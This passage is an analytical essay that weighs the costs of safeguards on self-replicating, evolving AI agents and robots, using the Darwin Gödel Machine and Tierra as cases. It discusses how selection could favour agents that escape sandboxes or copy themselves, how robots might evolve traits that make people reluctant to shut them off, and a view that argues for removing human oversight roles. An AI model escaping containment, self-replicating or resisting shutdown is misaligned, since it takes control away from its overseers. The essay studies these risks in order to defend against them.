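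The switch would stop evolution without shutting down the robots already in use. It would therefore serve as the "freeze switch" that Eiben wanted in 2012, provided that robots can't reproduce anywhere else. It wouldn't stop a dangerous robot that had already left the centre.

Eiben and colleagues suggest making robots depend on an ingredient whose supply people control, in case the robots find another way to reproduce. This safeguard currently requires almost no sacrifice, because no 3D printer can make a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors, so a reproduction centre already has to take these parts from a store. If printers become able to make them, keeping the safeguard will mean giving up the convenience of printing a whole robot.

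Researchers have only partly tested the reproduction centre. They have built automated or semi-automated facilities in Cambridge and Bristol. The Cambridge facility produced robots without sensors and tested them one at a time. The Bristol facility can automatically assemble robots with sensors. Both show that a machine can build robots from evolved specifications, but neither had to stop robots from reproducing elsewhere.

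Eiben and colleagues don't give a price for a centre, but transport could be a large part of it. They expect evolving robots to be useful in mines, on the seafloor and on other planets, where people can't easily redesign them. Central reproduction is most expensive in these places, where evolving robots would be most useful, because the centre has to deliver replacements there. If 100 robots on the seafloor each last a year, it has to deliver about two a week. Moving the centre to the seafloor would save on transport but make the centre harder to inspect.

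Their other proposals depend more on technology that doesn't exist yet. They would like simulations that predict where evolution is heading, but say this is beyond reach for complex robots in the real world. They also discuss building values into the robots, such as not wanting to reproduce outside the centre. Because evolution could change those values, the centre would have to check them in every newborn robot. A compulsory data recorder, like the one in an aircraft, would make it harder for robots to escape monitoring.

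### Caps and quotas

Capping the total population takes almost no extra work when a scheduler makes the copies, because the scheduler can stop copying at 100 agents. When agents copy themselves, the system has to block new copies or delete agents once the population reaches the cap.

A cap can hold even when evolution favours exceeding it. *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994) describes a version of Tierra in which programs could divide their work among several virtual processors. The first program used two. Its descendants evolved to use four, and some later programs used 16, the most the system allowed. They couldn't use more because they had no access to the code that enforced the limit.

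The main drawback of a cap is losing the work that extra agents would have done. If customers would pay for the work of 500 agents but the cap allows 100, the owner loses the income from the other 400. A business therefore has a stronger reason to raise the cap than a research laboratory does.

Quotas for lineages have a bigger drawback than a cap because they also hold back good agents. If each of 100 lineages has ten of the 1,000 places on a server, neither the fastest copiers nor the best programmers can take over. The experimenter could periodically give the worst lineages' places to the best ones, but she would have to pay for tests. Testing one member of each lineage on 50 tasks would cost about $29,000 at SWE-bench prices, compared with $290,000 for all 1,000 agents. The smaller test would be less reliable if members of a lineage differed a lot.

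A cap has little downside, but a lineage quota does more harm if the experimenter needs selection between lineages. The quota also requires her to record which lineage every copy belongs to, which is easy for a scheduler but harder if agents copy themselves across several machines.

### What to freeze

Freezing all heritable code would prevent the agents from evolving, but it would also stop them from improving. The experimenter can keep much of the improvement by having something other than the agents write the changes, as her laboratory does now.

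The Darwin Gödel Machine gives a rough estimate of what is lost by freezing only the code that makes the edits. When the first agent made every edit, the best SWE-bench score rose by 19 points for about $10,000. The full system gained 30 points for about $22,000, so each of the extra 11 points cost about twice as much as each of the first 19. Zhang and colleagues argue that the full system is still preferable because the frozen version's gains quickly tapered off, so a longer run might never have caught up. But these figures come from one SWE-bench run of each version, and a second run might give a different gap.

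Freezing the copying code, the selection rule and the test does much less to limit improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept all three fixed and still improved greatly. *Group-Evolving Agents* reports that the useful changes in its three best agents were mainly to workflows and tools, which agents can change without controlling reproduction.

Freezing the selection rule could mean missing a better one that an agent might invent. Early tests with hyperagents suggest that agents can do this, but we can't reliably estimate the gain from them. The experimenter could get some of the benefit by letting agents propose new rules and testing them in a separate run before adopting one, though that run could cost as much as the original.

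The frozen part could do more than score agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it. A halt would cost little in their system because the archive keeps the earlier agents. If the experimenter stopped the run during a 60-task test and discarded the agent being tested, she would lose at most about $350 of testing. The difficult part would be writing an evaluator that stops the run when it should.

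### Containment is not control of reproduction

Containment limits what a population can reach, while control of reproduction determines which members leave descendants. Either can exist without the other. Tierra's programs are contained, but nobody chooses which ones reproduce. A company may let millions of people use a chatbot over the internet while it alone decides when to make another copy.

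Ray calls Tierra's virtual computer a "containment facility". Its programs can't escape because they're written in a machine language that only the virtual computer runs. Parasites and defences against them still evolved inside it. Boudry likewise notes that Tierra's programs evolved without human oversight even though they were safely confined to a sandbox.

A sandbox hinders AI agents little if their work requires little contact with the outside world. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had no internet access through its command tool, but it could install common software from a local copy, which was enough for fixing bugs and writing programs. An agent that sells services or looks up current prices would need a connection, and simulating the outside world could be expensive or misleading.

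Containment also has to be stronger for AI agents than for Tierra's programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents are written in Python, which runs on most computers, so an escaped copy could work elsewhere if it had access to a language model. If agents inside the sandbox could copy themselves and competed for space, selection would favour any inherited ability to escape, because agents that got out would have more room for descendants. A scheduler that makes all the copies removes this advantage unless an agent can start copying itself once it gets out. Controlling reproduction therefore makes containment easier but doesn't replace it, because a single agent can do damage without leaving descendants.

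Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. That is reassuring about one system running older language models on coding tasks, but it doesn't show how well the sandbox would contain an agent that tried to escape. The researchers have also published their code, and they warn anyone who runs it that model-written code may behave destructively. Each user decides whether to keep the sandbox.

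### Complete control, records and release rules

Müller and colleagues put central human control of reproduction above all other guardrails, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists further measures from their paper, including human approval before an AI is deployed or hosts itself, a review of where modified models come from, routine tests for deception, licences and staged releases.

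The cost of human approval depends on how fast the agents reproduce. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a half-hour review of each of the 80 changes would take 40 hours. At $60 an hour, this would add $2,400, or about 11 per cent, to the cost of the run. The breeding laboratory makes 100 copies per round, so half-hour reviews would take 50 hours per round. If a round lasted a day, the laboratory would need more than six full-time reviewers. The experimenter could review only the 20 parents, but would miss faults introduced in the copies.

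Complete control is practical inside one laboratory, where a scheduler can make every copy. It becomes much harder when many people hold the same model. Central control would require authorities to restrict the publication of model weights or to monitor the computers that can run them. Small companies and independent researchers would lose access to models they now use freely. Even these measures might not work for models already in circulation.

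Müller and colleagues defend strong measures by arguing that society could collapse, so people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. But under the precautionary principle they quote, measures should be *cost-effective*. The principle clearly supports cheap steps such as keeping the scheduler out of the agents' reach. It gives less support to controls on all published models, unless somebody shows how much risk they would remove and at what cost. Preparing for the worst case also doesn't help anyone choose between two expensive safeguards that might each prevent it.

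Rana and Singh propose a more targeted approach. Developers would first check a system for the five properties that make up an evolutionary loop, then keep lineage records, and release the system only if it met fixed thresholds:

- It can't obtain cloud computers on its own or deploy itself without supervision.
- Every agent variant has a digital signature, and the developer can revoke it.
- It runs in a sandbox, with independent logs of its high-risk actions.
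- It has passed shutdown tests designed in advance, including tests under conditions that differ from those it was developed in.

Lineage records take little storage when agents consist of text. If each agent has one megabyte of heritable code, 1,000 rounds of 100 agents fill only 100 gigabytes. If the heritable code includes a full set of model weights, at 100 gigabytes per agent, a single round fills ten terabytes. A developer could usually store just the changes, but only if every agent starts from the same model.

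Some of these measures are already in use. Zhang and colleagues kept a complete record of their agents' changes and test results, which also lets them restore earlier versions. Tierra's genebank did something similar decades ago. Signing an agent adds little work for a developer, but it prevents copying only if the owners of other computers refuse to run unsigned agents. Rana and Singh propose their thresholds without data on how much they would cost or how well they would work.

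The ban on obtaining cloud computers would be especially restrictive for projects such as EternalSeedBox, which exist to let agents rent their own servers, but it would barely affect an ordinary coding agent. Boudry thinks the danger is less urgent but still supports the safety measures that Müller and colleagues propose against self-replicating AI, and says such agents "should likely be banned outright".

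### Who has a reason to drop a safeguard

A laboratory that wants to solve programming tasks has good reason to keep the scheduler and the ranking, because they also produce agents that program better. Researchers who want open-ended novelty have a reason to drop the ranking, because it removes agents whose value nobody can judge yet. Tierra wouldn't have produced parasites if Ray had kept only the programs that met a goal he had set.

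Ray also wanted a bigger world than one virtual computer, and in 1994 he was planning a reserve for digital organisms on thousands of networked machines, using spare processor time donated by their owners. He hoped that a more complex environment would lead to a burst of new forms, like the one early in the history of animals. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious, but they too suggest that future systems could evolve the tasks along with the agents and so avoid a single fixed objective.

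These researchers can keep some safeguards by letting natural selection run inside a sealed world, as Ray did, and capping that world's size. But a sealed world may eventually stop producing anything new, which would give them a stronger reason to connect it to something larger.

For a business, evaluation costs money and delays a release, and an agent that can rent servers and copy itself may earn more than one that has to wait for approval. Boudry cites an argument that competition also gives AI companies an incentive to build better tools for keeping their models aligned. This is plausible for behaviour that customers notice, such as rudeness or disobedience, but less convincing for lineage records or a protected selection rule, because customers can't easily tell whether a company has them.

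Others object to safeguards on principle. *Instrumental succession* recommends keeping people involved while AI improves itself, but also studying how and when to move them out of specific oversight roles. It warns against "unnecessary guardrails" that would stop AI systems from becoming more capable or communicating with each other. Whether a guardrail is unnecessary depends partly on its overhead, and a scheduler with almost no overhead is hard to reject for that reason.

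People may also not want to use a stop switch. Eiben and colleagues point out that robots could evolve big eyes or appealing sounds, which would make their owners reluctant to switch them off or more willing to let them reproduce. The robots wouldn't need to understand why this worked. Some people may come to see evolving robots as a form of life and think it wrong to end their evolution. Giving the decision to someone who doesn't work with the robots would reduce the effect of the robots' appeal, but it wouldn't address the moral objection.

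### The costs side by side

The table lists what each safeguard would cost and what the experimenter would lose without it. Dollar figures for the Darwin Gödel Machine refer to runs that produced 80 new agents.

| Safeguard | Cost | What is lost without it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scheduler on a server | Almost no money, some waiting | The power to refuse any copy and an exact count | Good for coding agents |
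| Reproduction centre for robots | A factory, transport and less use in remote places | The same power over new robots | **Thin:** prototypes exist, but nobody has tested them as a safeguard |
| Ranking by tests | About $13,000 to $22,000 a run on SWE-bench, much less on simpler tasks | The link between score and reproduction | Good for coding, **thin** where no automatic score exists |
| Tests for rare faults | About $17,500 per agent for a fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks | Warning of rare but serious failures | **Thin:** a calculation based on SWE-bench prices |
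| Cap on the population | The work that extra agents would have done | A limit on growth | Good in simulations, **thin** on open networks |
| Quota for each lineage | Record-keeping and slower improvement | Protection against the fastest copiers | **Thin:** mostly calculation |
| Freezing the copying code, selection rule and test | A few file permissions and any gain from better rules | The experimenter's control over who reproduces | Fairly good, but **thin** on the lost gains |
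| Freezing the code that makes edits | 11 points on SWE-bench, though the run costs less than half as much | A fixed, predictable source of variation | **Thin:** one SWE-bench run of each version |
| Freezing all heritable code | All improvement through evolution | Certainty that the agents won't evolve | Follows from the definition of evolution |
| Sandbox | Little for coding, much more for work that needs the internet | A barrier between the agents and other computers | **Thin** on how well it holds against capable agents |
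| Lineage records | Little for text, more for model weights | The ability to trace descendants and undo changes | Good |
| Human approval of each change | About $2,400 for 80 half-hour reviews | A chance to stop a bad change before it spreads | **Thin:** the review time is an assumption |
| Stop switch | Little if the system saves its work | A quick way to end reproduction | **Thin** for robots and for agents on many computers |
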